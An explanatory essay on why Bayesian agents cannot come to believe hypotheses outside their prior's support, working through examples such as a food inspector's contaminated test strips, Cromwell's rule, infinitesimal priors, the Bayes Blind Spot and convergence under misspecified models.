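# Why Bayesian agents cannot learn outside the support of their prior, and the problem of a "none of the above" hypothesis

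## What is a Bayesian agent, and what is the support of its prior?

A Bayesian agent is an idealized reasoner that changes its degrees of belief as evidence comes in. It starts with a set of rival hypotheses and, for each, a number that measures how strongly it believes that hypothesis. After each observation, it shifts belief towards the hypotheses under which that observation was more probable. Statisticians use Bayesian reasoning to estimate unknown quantities from data, and many philosophers of science treat it as the best available model of how evidence supports a theory.

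A Bayesian agent can shift belief only among the hypotheses it starts with. If the true hypothesis is missing or has prior probability zero, no observation can make the agent believe it, because updating multiplies the prior probability by a number that depends on the evidence, and zero times any number is zero. An obvious fix is to add the hypothesis that something else is true, but that hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so it is unclear how evidence could count for or against it.

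### Hypotheses and degrees of belief

A probability is a number between 0 and 1. *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Strevens, 2012) gives three rules for probabilities. No probability is negative. An outcome that is certain to happen has probability 1. If two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. For example, a fair die shows a two or a four with probability 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/3.

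Bayesians apply the same rules to belief. An agent that believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow must believe to degree 0.2 that it will not. These numbers traditionally get their meaning from betting. An agent with a 0.8 degree of belief in rain will risk up to four dollars to win one if it rains. By the third rule, the agent has a total of 1 to distribute over a set of rival hypotheses, so raising the probability of one lowers the combined probability of the others.

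Here, a hypothesis is a statement that gives every possible observation a probability. For example, "each raven has a probability of one half of being black, independently of the others" is a hypothesis, since it gives a black raven followed by a white one a probability of one quarter (if black and white are the only colours). "Ravens tend to be dark" is too vague to give such probabilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, go further and identify a hypothesis with its probabilities for the possible data, leaving aside any scientific theory behind them. Even a deterministic theory can be a hypothesis in this sense. Newton's mechanics gives probabilities for the next observation when combined with measured masses and velocities, because the measurements contain errors.

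The one half in the raven hypothesis is a claim about ravens, separate from the agent's degree of belief in the hypothesis, which might be 0.9 or 0.001. Strevens connects the two numbers by a principle that most Bayesians accept in some form: if the agent supposes that a hypothesis is true, it should expect an observation to exactly the degree that the hypothesis makes it probable.

### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' theorem

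The agent's probabilities for its hypotheses before it takes a piece of evidence into account are its prior. The probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Getting from one to the other requires the notion of conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. The definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

provided that P(B) is not zero. For a fair die, the probability of a two given that the number is even is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Learning that the number is even removes the odd faces, and the three that remain share the whole probability among them.

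Now let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence. By the definition, the probability that both are true equals P(E | H) × P(H), and it also equals P(H | E) × P(E). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

On the right, P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(E | H) is its likelihood, the probability that it gives to the evidence. The denominator P(E) is the marginal probability, the agent's overall probability for the evidence, and it is the average of all the likelihoods weighted by the prior:

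P(E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) + …

The sum runs over every hypothesis the agent has. Every posterior has the same divisor, P(E), so dividing by it doesn't change the hypotheses' relative probabilities and only makes them sum to 1. Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Bayesian Statistics*, recommend remembering the theorem as a "reweighting rule". The agent multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by the likelihood, then divides by P(E).

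In an example from Strevens, an amateur ornithologist considers three hypotheses: that a raven is black with probability 1, with probability 1/2, or with probability 0. Each hypothesis starts with probability 1/3, so the marginal probability of observing a black raven is 1/3 + 1/6 + 0, or 1/2. After one black raven is observed, the probability of the first hypothesis doubles to 2/3, the second stays at 1/3 and the third drops to 0. After a second black raven, the remaining two hypotheses have probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, and after a third, 8/9 and 1/9. The probability of the second hypothesis falls with each further black raven but never reaches zero, because black ravens are always possible under that hypothesis.

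Bayes' theorem relates an agent's probabilities to one another at a single time. The rule for changing them over time is separate and is called conditionalization. Under this rule, an agent that learns E and nothing else replaces each old probability P(H) with the old conditional probability P(H | E). To show that the rule is independent of the laws of probability, Strevens imagines a mental Frankenstein's monster, a stream of thought stitched together from fragments of different people's minds. Its beliefs could obey those laws at each moment and still make no sense from one moment to the next. Conditionalization links an agent's earlier beliefs to its later ones. In the usual picture, it is also the only way an agent's beliefs about hypotheses change, apart from the act of observation that triggers it.

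### The support of a prior

For a finite list of hypotheses, the support of the prior is the set of hypotheses with positive probability. The ornithologist's prior has all three raven hypotheses in its support. After the ornithologist sees one black raven, only two still have positive probability.

Many problems involve a continuum of hypotheses, which requires a more careful definition of support. For example, a coin's unknown bias θ, its probability of heads, may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent with no opinion about the coin might spread its belief evenly over that range, which gives the uniform prior in the problem that Bayes himself solved. The probability that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.7 is then 0.1, and the probability that it lies between 0.64 and 0.65 is 0.01, but the probability of any exact value, such as 0.64, is zero. If the support were the set of hypotheses with positive probability,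 the support of this uniform prior would therefore be empty.

A value belongs to the support of a prior if every open interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, define the support more generally as the smallest closed set that has probability 1. If an agent spreads its belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin, the support is the whole range from 0 to 1. If the agent is convinced that the coin does not favour tails, and spreads its belief evenly from 0.5 to 1, the support is only that upper half. A bias of 0.3 is then outside the support, because the interval from 0.25 to 0.35 has zero probability. A bias of exactly 0.5 is inside, because every open interval around it includes a range of values just above 0.5, which has positive probability.

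Updating works as before, with the height of a curve in place of a list of weights. At each value of θ, the agent multiplies the height by the likelihood, then rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1. Seven heads in twenty tosses turn the flat line of the even prior into a hump that peaks at 0.35, and the hump narrows with more tosses. According to Diaconis and Freedman, the hump closes in on the coin's true bias if and only if that bias is in the support of the prior, meaning that the prior puts positive probability on every open interval around it.

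Even a prior that covers every bias from 0 to 1 includes only hypotheses in which the coin has one fixed bias and its tosses do not influence each other. A device that strictly alternates between heads and tails fits none of these hypotheses, and an agent watching it would become confident that the bias is one half and miss the pattern. Wenmackers and Romeijn likewise point out that when an agent's explicit hypotheses have this form, the possibilities outside its list include both other values of the bias and processes that have no fixed bias.

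### Ruled out, or never thought of

A hypothesis can be absent from the support because the agent considered it and ruled it out, or because the agent never thought of it. Someone who has dismissed an idea holds an opinion about it, perhaps with reasons. If the idea never occurred to them, they hold no opinion, and it would seem natural to say that its probability is undefined.

Standard Bayesianism nevertheless treats the two alike. Wenmackers and Romeijn show why by placing the agent's list inside the set of all probability functions over the possible evidence. The probabilities of the listed hypotheses already add up to 1, so every other hypothesis in the larger set has probability zero, whether the agent rejected it or has never heard of it. The agent with the short list is therefore certain that the truth is on the list, and if its degrees of belief guide its bets, it should stake any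 sum at any odds that no better theory will ever turn up. Strevens doubts that a scientist would take such a bet, at least in most circumstances.

The marginal probability is calculated as an average over all the hypotheses, which requires that they exhaust the possibilities. Strevens calls this "perhaps the shakiest" of the assumptions behind the calculation, since the most striking advances in science are those in which an entirely new explanation appears. The worry is older than modern Bayesianism. Wenmackers and Romeijn cite the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked in 1906 whether two hypotheses in physics ever leave as little room for a third as two contradictory theorems in geometry do. His example was light, which he suggested might be something other than particles or waves. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009), an essay on method in astronomy, goes further and holds that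 no scientific investigator ever has an exhaustive set of hypotheses. That is hard to dispute for theories of the universe. It is less convincing for the few questions worth investigating that resemble a draw from an urn whose contents somebody has counted.

### The food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example small enough to calculate by hand. A food safety inspector visits a restaurant anonymously to find out whether its kitchen takes the legally required precautions against food poisoning. She orders several dishes and tests each for a harmful strain of *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish tests positive with probability 0.01 if the kitchen is clean and 0.2 if it is careless. She has no idea which kind of kitchen it is and gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half.

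She tests five dishes, and all five come up positive.

If the kitchen is clean, the probability of that result is 0.01 multiplied by itself five times over, or 10⁻¹⁰, one in ten billion. If it is careless, the probability is 0.2⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, about one in three thousand. The marginal probability of the evidence is the average of the two:

½ × 10⁻¹⁰ + ½ × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability of a clean kitchen as ½ × 10⁻¹⁰ divided by 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. The posterior probability of a careless kitchen is about 0.9999997, more than three million times as high.

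A positive test is twenty times more probable in a careless kitchen than in a clean one, so each dish that tests positive multiplies the odds that the kitchen is careless by twenty.

| Positive tests so far | Probability that the kitchen is clean | Probability that it is careless | Probability that the next dish tests positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.191 |
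| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.1995 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.99988 | 0.19998 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.9999997 | 0.2000 |

By the second dish she is nearly certain that the kitchen is careless, but her predictions stop improving almost immediately. After five positive tests in a row, she still gives a sixth dish an 80% chance of testing negative, because the worst possibility she has allowed for is a careless kitchen, where most dishes are free of infection.

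She has not allowed for the possibility that the test strips are contaminated. A contaminated strip turns positive whatever is on the plate, so under that hypothesis five positives out of five had probability 1, which is 3,125 times their probability under the careless kitchen. She took it for granted that the strips worked, which in a standard Bayesian model amounts to giving contamination probability zero. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's story, the run of positive tests prompts her to think of contamination, but this happens outside Bayes' theorem, which only redistributed her belief between the two hypotheses about the kitchen.

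Her arithmetic is correct, and so are the likelihoods for the two hypotheses she considered. Five dishes can test positive or negative in 32 different ways, and the result she saw was the least probable of these in a careless kitchen. How can an agent follow the rules exactly and still become almost certain of a hypothesis under which its own evidence was so improbable?

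## Why can no evidence carry the agent outside the support?

The inspector became almost certain that the kitchen was careless because Bayes' theorem compares the hypotheses on her list only with one another, and five positive tests were far more improbable in a clean kitchen. Contaminated strips would have explained the tests better than either, but that hypothesis had prior probability zero, so its posterior probability is

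1 × 0 / (1.6 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.

For any hypothesis H with a prior of zero, the posterior is P(E | H) × 0 / P(E), which is zero for any evidence E to which the agent gave positive probability. This holds even when the likelihood P(E | H) is 1, the highest possible value. More data doesn't help, because the posterior after one observation is the prior for the next, so H enters every later calculation at zero too.

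Unlike a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise, even a tiny nonzero prior can grow large. Suppose the inspector had given contamination a probability of one in a million and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. Five positive tests would have raised the probability of contamination to only about 0.6%. But each further positive is five times as probable with contaminated strips as in a careless kitchen, so the probability would have reached 44% after eight positives and 80% after nine.

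### Events, intervals and exact values

The limit also applies to events, such as a coin's bias lying between 0.65 and 0.75. If an event A has prior probability zero, "A and E" also has probability zero, because it cannot be more probable than A alone. P(A | E) is therefore zero too. Mathematicians say that the posterior is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, meaning that every event with probability zero under the prior also has probability zero under the posterior. An event with prior probability 1 keeps that probability, because its negation has probability 0 and no evidence can raise it.

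Updating also reduces more probabilities to zero. When the ornithologist saw one black raven, the probability that no ravens are black dropped to zero, and it would stay there even if the bird turned out to be a crow. Gyenis and Rédei (2017), in *General properties of Bayesian learning as statistical inference determined by conditional expectations*, note that ordinary conditionalization can never produce a distribution in which every possible event has positive probability. At the very least, the negation of the evidence has probability zero after the update.

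An agent with a continuous prior can learn the approximate value of a parameter, even though every exact value keeps probability zero. Suppose the agent has a uniform prior over a coin's bias. The interval from 0.65 to 0.75 starts with probability 0.1, rises to about 0.73 after 70 heads in 100 tosses, and has more than 0.99 after 700 heads in 1,000. The probability that the bias is exactly 0.7 remains zero throughout. This hardly matters for predicting tosses, because a bias of 0.7001 gives almost the same predictions.

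Now suppose the agent spreads its belief evenly from 0 to 0.5 and gives no probability to higher values. The interval from 0.65 to 0.75 has prior probability zero, so it has posterior probability zero after any number of tosses. Seven hundred heads in a thousand tosses concentrate the agent's belief just below 0.5 but cannot move any of it above 0.5.

The zeros at exact values do matter when the question is whether an exact value is true. An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads gives zero probability to the coin being perfectly fair, and no results can raise it, however even they are. To learn that the coin is fair, the agent has to start with positive probability on exactly 0.5. If it puts half its belief there and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1, then 50 heads in 100 tosses raise the probability that the coin is perfectly fair from 0.5 to about 0.89.

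### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalization applies when the agent becomes certain of its evidence. Often an observation only makes something more probable, as when one glimpses a colour in bad light. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent divides the possibilities into cells E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience gives the cells new probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and the agent keeps its old conditional probabilities within each cell:

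P_new(H) = q₁ × P_old(H | E₁) + q₂ × P_old(H | E₂) + …

Balázs Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, states the rule for cells that all have positive prior probability. If one cell becomes certain, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

Suppose the inspector reads her first strip by candlelight and is only 70% sure that it is positive. The probability of a careless kitchen is 0.952 given a positive test and 0.447 given a negative one, so her new probability for it is 0.7 × 0.952 + 0.3 × 0.447, or about 0.80. Her new probability for contaminated strips is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0, which is still zero. The same happens to any hypothesis that starts at zero, because its probability is zero given every possible test result, and averaging those zeros with any weights gives zero.

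Gyenis gives another example, in which Alice and Bob consider whether it will rain and whether RoboCop will get wet. Both start with a probability of 2/3 for rain, and they give RoboCop an even chance of getting wet if it rains and no chance if it doesn't. This leaves three outcomes with probability 1/3 each: he gets wet in the rain, he stays dry in the rain, or it doesn't rain. Alice first lowers her probability of rain to 1/2 and then raises her probability that he gets wet to 1/2. Bob makes the same two changes in the opposite order. Alice ends with a probability of 1/2 that RoboCop gets wet in the rain, while Bob ends with 1/3. But neither ever gives any probability to RoboCop getting wet without rain, for example from a garden hose.

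Gyenis shows that if the number of cells is finite, the agent could have reached the same result by conditionalizing in the ordinary way on some proposition in a richer set, such as one about the exact look of the sky. All the old propositions keep their probabilities in the richer set, so any that had probability zero still have probability zero.

### Evidence that itself had probability zero

The proof assumed that P(E) was positive. If the agent observes something it gave probability zero, the usual definition of conditional probability requires dividing by zero, so the agent has no posterior. This would happen to someone who was certain that all ravens are black and then saw a white one.

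Some philosophers avoid the division by taking conditional probability as basic. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, discusses a version due to Karl Popper, in which P(A | B) always has a value and must only satisfy

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B).

When P(B) is zero, both sides of the product rule P(A and B) = P(A | B)P(B) are zero whatever P(A | B) is. The agent can therefore have any conditional probability from 0 to 1, even for an A that had probability zero. Suppose an agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias learns from the manufacturer that the bias is either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.7, which had probability zero under that prior. The agent can have a conditional probability of one half for each value, so the probability of "exactly 0.7" jumps from 0 to 1/2, and ordinary tosses can then change it further.

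This exception to the limit is real but narrow. It applies only when the evidence itself had probability zero, so the five positive tests, which had a probability of about one in six thousand, do not qualify. Coin tosses do not qualify either. If an agent spreads its belief evenly over the biases from 0 to 0.5, every finite sequence of heads and tails has positive probability, even a thousand heads in a row. Only a complete infinite sequence would have probability zero, and no one can observe all of it. Jeffrey's rule does not widen the exception, as Easwaran observes, because it relies on the same conditional probabilities. The agent must also already have a conditional probability for the case in question, and an inspector who has never thought of contamination has no plan for what to believe if the strips turn out to be bad.

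Easwaran uses the exception to defend probability zero against the charge of stubbornness. If propositions with probability zero can be evidence, an agent can come to believe other such propositions. If they can't, perhaps because they are too precise for any human to observe, it isn't stubborn to go on doubting them. The defence is convincing for a claim such as "the bias is exactly 0.7", because no measurement could distinguish that bias from nearby values. It is less convincing for the contaminated strips. Even if the inspector never observes contamination directly, a run of positive tests is ordinary evidence that ought to make her believe in it.

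### Cromwell's rule and its price

The natural precaution is to reserve prior probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. He thought a prior of one in a million was enough, but an agent that starts at zero will not believe it even if an army of astronauts returns with the cheese.

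Philosophers call a close relative of the rule "regularity". In Easwaran's formulation, a rational agent gives probability zero only to what it considers impossible. David Lewis argued for regularity in 1980 on the ground that an agent without it would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". But regularity constrains only the possibilities an agent represents. If contamination never occurred to the inspector, it may not be among them, and she could satisfy regularity and still be unable to learn of it from any evidence.

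Even among hypotheses that the agent can describe, at most countably many incompatible ones can have positive probability, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and onwards without leaving any out. At most one can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can be above 1/3, and in general fewer than n can be above 1/n, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Any positive probability is above 1/n for some n, so one can list all the hypotheses with positive probability by taking those above 1/2, then any others above 1/3, then any others above 1/4, and so on, adding only finitely many at each step. The possible biases of a coin are not countable, so any prior gives probability zero to all but countably many exact biases.

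One reply is that an agent only needs probabilities for what it can describe. Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, suggests that a fixed language can describe only countably many situations, though he adds that a rich enough language raises some worries in set theory. He also states that, for any countable family of events closed under "not" and "or", some ordinary prior gives every possible event in the family a positive probability. If the family is infinite, we can build such a prior by numbering the possible events, picking one outcome from each, and adding 1/2 to the weight of the first outcome picked, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on.

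That answers the counting argument for a fixed language. But the resulting prior is rather arbitrary, since it favours whichever outcomes somebody happened to pick, and a new theory may need words that the old language lacked. In the later paper *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) argues more modestly that the standard puzzles about infinite sequences of tosses and continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice, and that for the cases that do, one can choose an ordinary probability measure that preserves enough regularity.

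### Would infinitesimal probabilities help?

Lewis and Brian Skyrms instead proposed giving the remaining hypotheses infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson constructed the hyperreals, number systems that include such quantities and otherwise behave much like the real numbers. An agent using them could give a positive probability to every exact bias of a coin.

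An infinitesimal prior technically satisfies Cromwell's rule but does almost nothing to help the agent learn. Suppose the inspector gives contamination an infinitesimal prior ε. After five positive tests its posterior is about ε divided by 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, or 6,250 ε, which is still infinitesimal. Each further positive test multiplies it by about five, and no finite number of such tests can raise it to one in a million. Easwaran shows more generally that a hypothesis with an infinitesimal prior can become probable only on evidence that also had an infinitesimal probability, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero can become probable only on evidence that had probability zero.

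Regularity faces other objections. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that no regular assignment exists on a large enough set of possibilities, even with hyperreal values. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, describes the worry behind such proofs as being that infinitesimals only postpone the problem to larger infinities. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* points out that even for simple countable sets of outcomes, shifting or rotating a set can change its probability under a regular assignment, which is a problem for anyone who wants probabilities to respect the symmetries of space.

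Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) defend infinitesimals in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, where they develop a full theory of them and reply to Easwaran and Pruss, among others. Easwaran would instead keep the zero probabilities and use the agent's set of possibilities and its conditional probabilities to separate the improbable from the impossible. Thong (2023) offers a counterexample to that approach in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues that every probability assignment has uncountably many trouble spots, where a genuine possibility has probability zero, an infinitesimal probability, a vague one or none at all. The outcome of this dispute matters little for an agent that learns from finitely many ordinary observations, because such an agent needs a positive real-number probability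 for the hypothesis, or at least for every interval around it.

### The Bayes Blind Spot

A prior also restricts learning in a way that, as Gyenis and Rédei stress, has nothing to do with the familiar fact that conditionalization keeps zero probabilities at zero. *Having a look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (Rédei, 2019) defines an agent's Bayes Blind Spot as the set of probability distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to its prior but that it cannot reach by a single conditionalization, even on uncertain evidence.

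They arise because Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of all the outcomes within a cell by the same factor. Shattuck and Wagner (2022), in *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot*, derive a simple test for priors that give every outcome a positive probability. Divide the new probability of each outcome by its old probability. If two outcomes have the same ratio, the agent can put them in one cell and reach the new distribution in a single update. If all the ratios differ, it cannot. (The test leaves out the case where every outcome has a cell to itself, since the agent would then simply be replacing all its probabilities at once.)

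Alice initially gave each of her three outcomes a probability of 1/3. She ended with 1/2 for "wet in the rain", 1/6 for "dry in the rain" and 1/3 for "no rain". The ratios of her final to initial probabilities, 3/2, 1/2 and 1, all differ, so her final beliefs were in the Blind Spot of her prior, and she needed two updates to reach them.

Most distributions lie in the Blind Spot. Rédei reports that if there are finitely many outcomes, the Blind Spot has the same measure as the set of all distributions, so a distribution picked at random will almost surely fall inside it. This is because two ratios agree only by coincidence. Shattuck and Wagner prove similar results for countably many outcomes, and show that a set just as large lies in the Blind Spots of countably many priors at once. They conjecture that Bayesian learning may contribute just as much to large Blind Spots as the limits that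 priors impose.

The Blind Spot can affect an agent's decisions. In *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space*, Gyenis, Rédei and Wroński (2026) consider an agent that learns the true probability of each cell in some division of the outcomes, but not of every individual outcome. They prove that the true distribution is in the agent's Blind Spot exactly when there is a choice between two actions where the agent will either prefer the worse action or be indifferent, whichever single division it learns about.

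Suppose the true probabilities are the ones Alice ended with, and somebody offers her a bet at the start. She wins $5 if it rains and RoboCop gets wet, loses $11 if it rains and he stays dry, and loses $1 if it doesn't rain.

| What Alice learns | Wet in the rain | Dry in the rain | No rain | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −$2.33 |
| "Wet in the rain" has probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −$0.50 |
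| "Dry in the rain" has probability 1/6 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 | −$0.17 |
| "No rain" has probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −$2.33 |
| All three probabilities | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +$0.33 |

The bet is worth taking, but Alice turns it down whichever of the three facts she learns. She would also have turned it down without learning any of them, and Gyenis and colleagues prove that whenever every such update leads to the same choice, the agent would have made that choice anyway. Partial information of this kind may therefore fail to correct a bad choice, but the possible updates never all reverse a good one.

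The "Blind Spot" problem is less serious than its name suggests. Any two of the three facts determine the third, so Alice needs only one more piece of information to see that the bet is good. Gyenis and Rédei also prove that an inaccessible distribution becomes accessible if the agent can enlarge its set of propositions. Neither remedy works for a prior probability of zero. Even if Alice learned all three probabilities in the table and added any number of propositions about clouds and umbrellas, she would still assign zero probability to RoboCop getting wet on a dry day, as long as her old probabilities carried over.

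## What does the agent come to believe when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

An agent's probabilities add up to 1, so if the true hypothesis is missing, the agent must assign all of its probability to false ones. We start with the case in which the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, because it shows how much the agent loses when the truth is missing.

### When the truth has a share of the prior

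Suppose that one of the agent's hypotheses, T, is true, meaning that its probabilities are the ones that govern the data, and that the agent gave it a prior probability a greater than zero. The agent's overall probability for any event A is then

P(A) = a × T(A) + (1 − a) × P′(A),

where P′ is the average over the agent's other hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, borrow a phrase from the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer for this situation: the agent holds a "grain of truth". The grain can be as small as one likes, as long as it isn't zero.

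In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem about such agents. It assumes that every event with positive probability under the true hypothesis also has positive probability for the agent. Write Eₙ for the first n observations. The theorem states that, with true probability 1,

sup |P(A | Eₙ) − T(A | Eₙ)| → 0 as n grows,

where "sup" stands for the largest gap over all events A, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. This is strong merging. A grain of truth satisfies the assumption, because P(A) is at least a × T(A), so any event with positive probability under T has positive probability for the agent too.

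Adding up the agent's losses shows roughly why this works. A forecaster that gives probability p to what happens has a log loss of −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain of the outcome and grows as p shrinks. The agent's probability for the whole run of data is at least a times the probability under T, so its total loss exceeds that of T by at most ln(1/a), however long the run. For a prior of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats. On average, any forecast that differs from the true probabilities adds extra loss, so infinitely many errors of the same size would exceed this limit. The expected extra loss over the entire remaining future has to shrink to zero, so the agent ends up nearly right about distant events as well as the next one.

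The limit is easiest to see when the true hypothesis is deterministic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) considers a forecaster that always guesses the outcome it finds most probable. Whenever it guesses wrong, it had given the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence at least halves. That probability can never drop below the prior probability of the true hypothesis. A forecaster that gave the true sequence a prior of one in a million will therefore make at most 19 wrong guesses.

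The earlier example of the ornithologist, who gave equal probability to ravens being black with chance 1, 1/2 or 0, shows what strong merging adds. After n black ravens, the ornithologist's probability that every future raven will be black is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1024/1025 after ten ravens. If all ravens really are black, the ornithologist comes to believe a claim about unlimited numbers of birds after seeing only a few.

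### Good predictions without a grain of truth

A grain of truth is sufficient for good predictions, but it isn't necessary. Take a coin with bias 0.7 and an agent with a uniform prior over biases. The exact bias has probability zero, so the agent has no grain of truth. Its probability that the next toss is heads, after k heads in n tosses, follows a rule due to Laplace:

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast probability of heads is 0.696, and after 700 in 1,000 it is 0.6996. Leike notes that the forecasts approach the true bias whatever that bias is. This is called weak merging, which is defined only for forecasts of the next outcome. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that it is equivalent to merging over any fixed number of future outcomes, such as the next hundred tosses.

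The agent does not merge strongly with the truth. The share of heads over infinitely many tosses has a true probability of 1 of settling at exactly 0.7, but the agent gave this event probability zero, and no finite run of tosses can change that. Likewise, an ornithologist might start with a uniform prior over the chance that a raven is black. After seeing a thousand ravens, all black, the ornithologist would give probability 1001/1002 to the next one being black, but would still give probability zero to all future ravens being black.

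No other prior would solve the problem for every coin, because no predictor merges strongly with all the possible biases, as Ryabko (2020) observes in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. To merge strongly with a given bias, an agent must give positive probability to the event that the long-run share of heads equals that bias. These events are mutually exclusive, so at most countably many can have positive probability, but there are uncountably many biases.

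This failure does not matter for most purposes, since nobody ever observes a long-run share. Ryabko considers strong merging too demanding to be practical, and Sterkenburg and de Heide remark that it covers events nobody could ever verify. The uniform prior predicts well because it gives positive probability to every interval around 0.7. The problem is serious when the prior gives no probability to anything near the truth.

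### The nearest false hypothesis

Suppose that a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7, and gives them equal priors. Both are false, so the agent's model is misspecified. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, or 2. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by about 1.14, so the odds grow without limit over a long run of fair tosses.

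The general rule uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting with a hypothesis h instead of the true probabilities p:

D(p, h) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / h(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is zero if h gives the true probabilities and positive otherwise. For the fair coin, the divergences of the two hypotheses are

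D(0.4) = ½ ln(0.5/0.4) + ½ ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.020 nats,

D(0.7) = ½ ln(0.5/0.7) + ½ ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats.

On average, each toss adds the difference, about 0.067, to the log odds of 0.4 against 0.7. After 100 tosses the expected log odds are 6.7, or odds of about 800 to 1. At those odds the agent is 99.9% sure that the bias is 0.4.

Luck still matters after 100 tosses. The odds favoring 0.4 over 0.7 are about 800 to 1 with exactly 50 heads, but only about 1.5 to 1 with 55 heads and more than 400,000 to 1 with 45. The agent has about a 14% chance of preferring 0.7 at that point. After 1,000 tosses that chance is below one in a thousand, and the odds for 0.4 are typically around 10²⁹ to 1, so more data makes the agent more confident of a false hypothesis.

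The restaurant inspector became nearly certain for the same reason. If her strips were contaminated and every dish would test positive, the divergence was ln 5 (1.6 nats) for the careless kitchen and ln 100 (4.6 nats) for the clean one. The difference is ln 20 because each positive test multiplied the odds of a careless kitchen by 20.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set of hypotheses he called the "asymptotic carrier". For independent observations, these are the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest divergence from the data's actual distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer sets of hypotheses and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.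 For example, the agent mentioned earlier, which spread its belief evenly over biases from 0 to 0.5 and then saw 70% heads, concentrated its belief just below 0.5 because those were the biases closest to 0.7 that its prior allowed.

The "nearest" hypothesis is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth, which may not be the one closest in the ordinary sense. A bias of 0.552 is slightly closer to 0.7 than to 0.4, but 0.4 has the smaller divergence, so the agent would settle on 0.4. The divergence is large when a hypothesis gives a low probability to something that happens often, and a bias of 0.7 gives tails a probability of only 0.3, when its true probability is 0.448.

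By Berk's result, the agent ends up with the best hypothesis available, but how good that is depends on which hypotheses it started with. With a fine grid of biases, the nearest would be almost right. With only 0.4 and 0.7, the agent becomes practically certain of a bias that a long record of tosses plainly contradicts. It can't detect this from its posterior, which only compares the hypotheses with one another. It would need a different kind of check to notice that both fit badly.

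### When two false hypotheses tie

Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never converges in any sense. It is easy to see how this can happen with a fair coin and the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3, which are equally far from the truth. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so with equal priors the odds are always

2^(heads − tails).

The exponent is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal chance. Such a walk reaches every level, however high or low, infinitely often. The agent will therefore become 99.9% confident that the bias is 2/3, later 99.9% confident that it is 1/3, and keep switching between the two forever.

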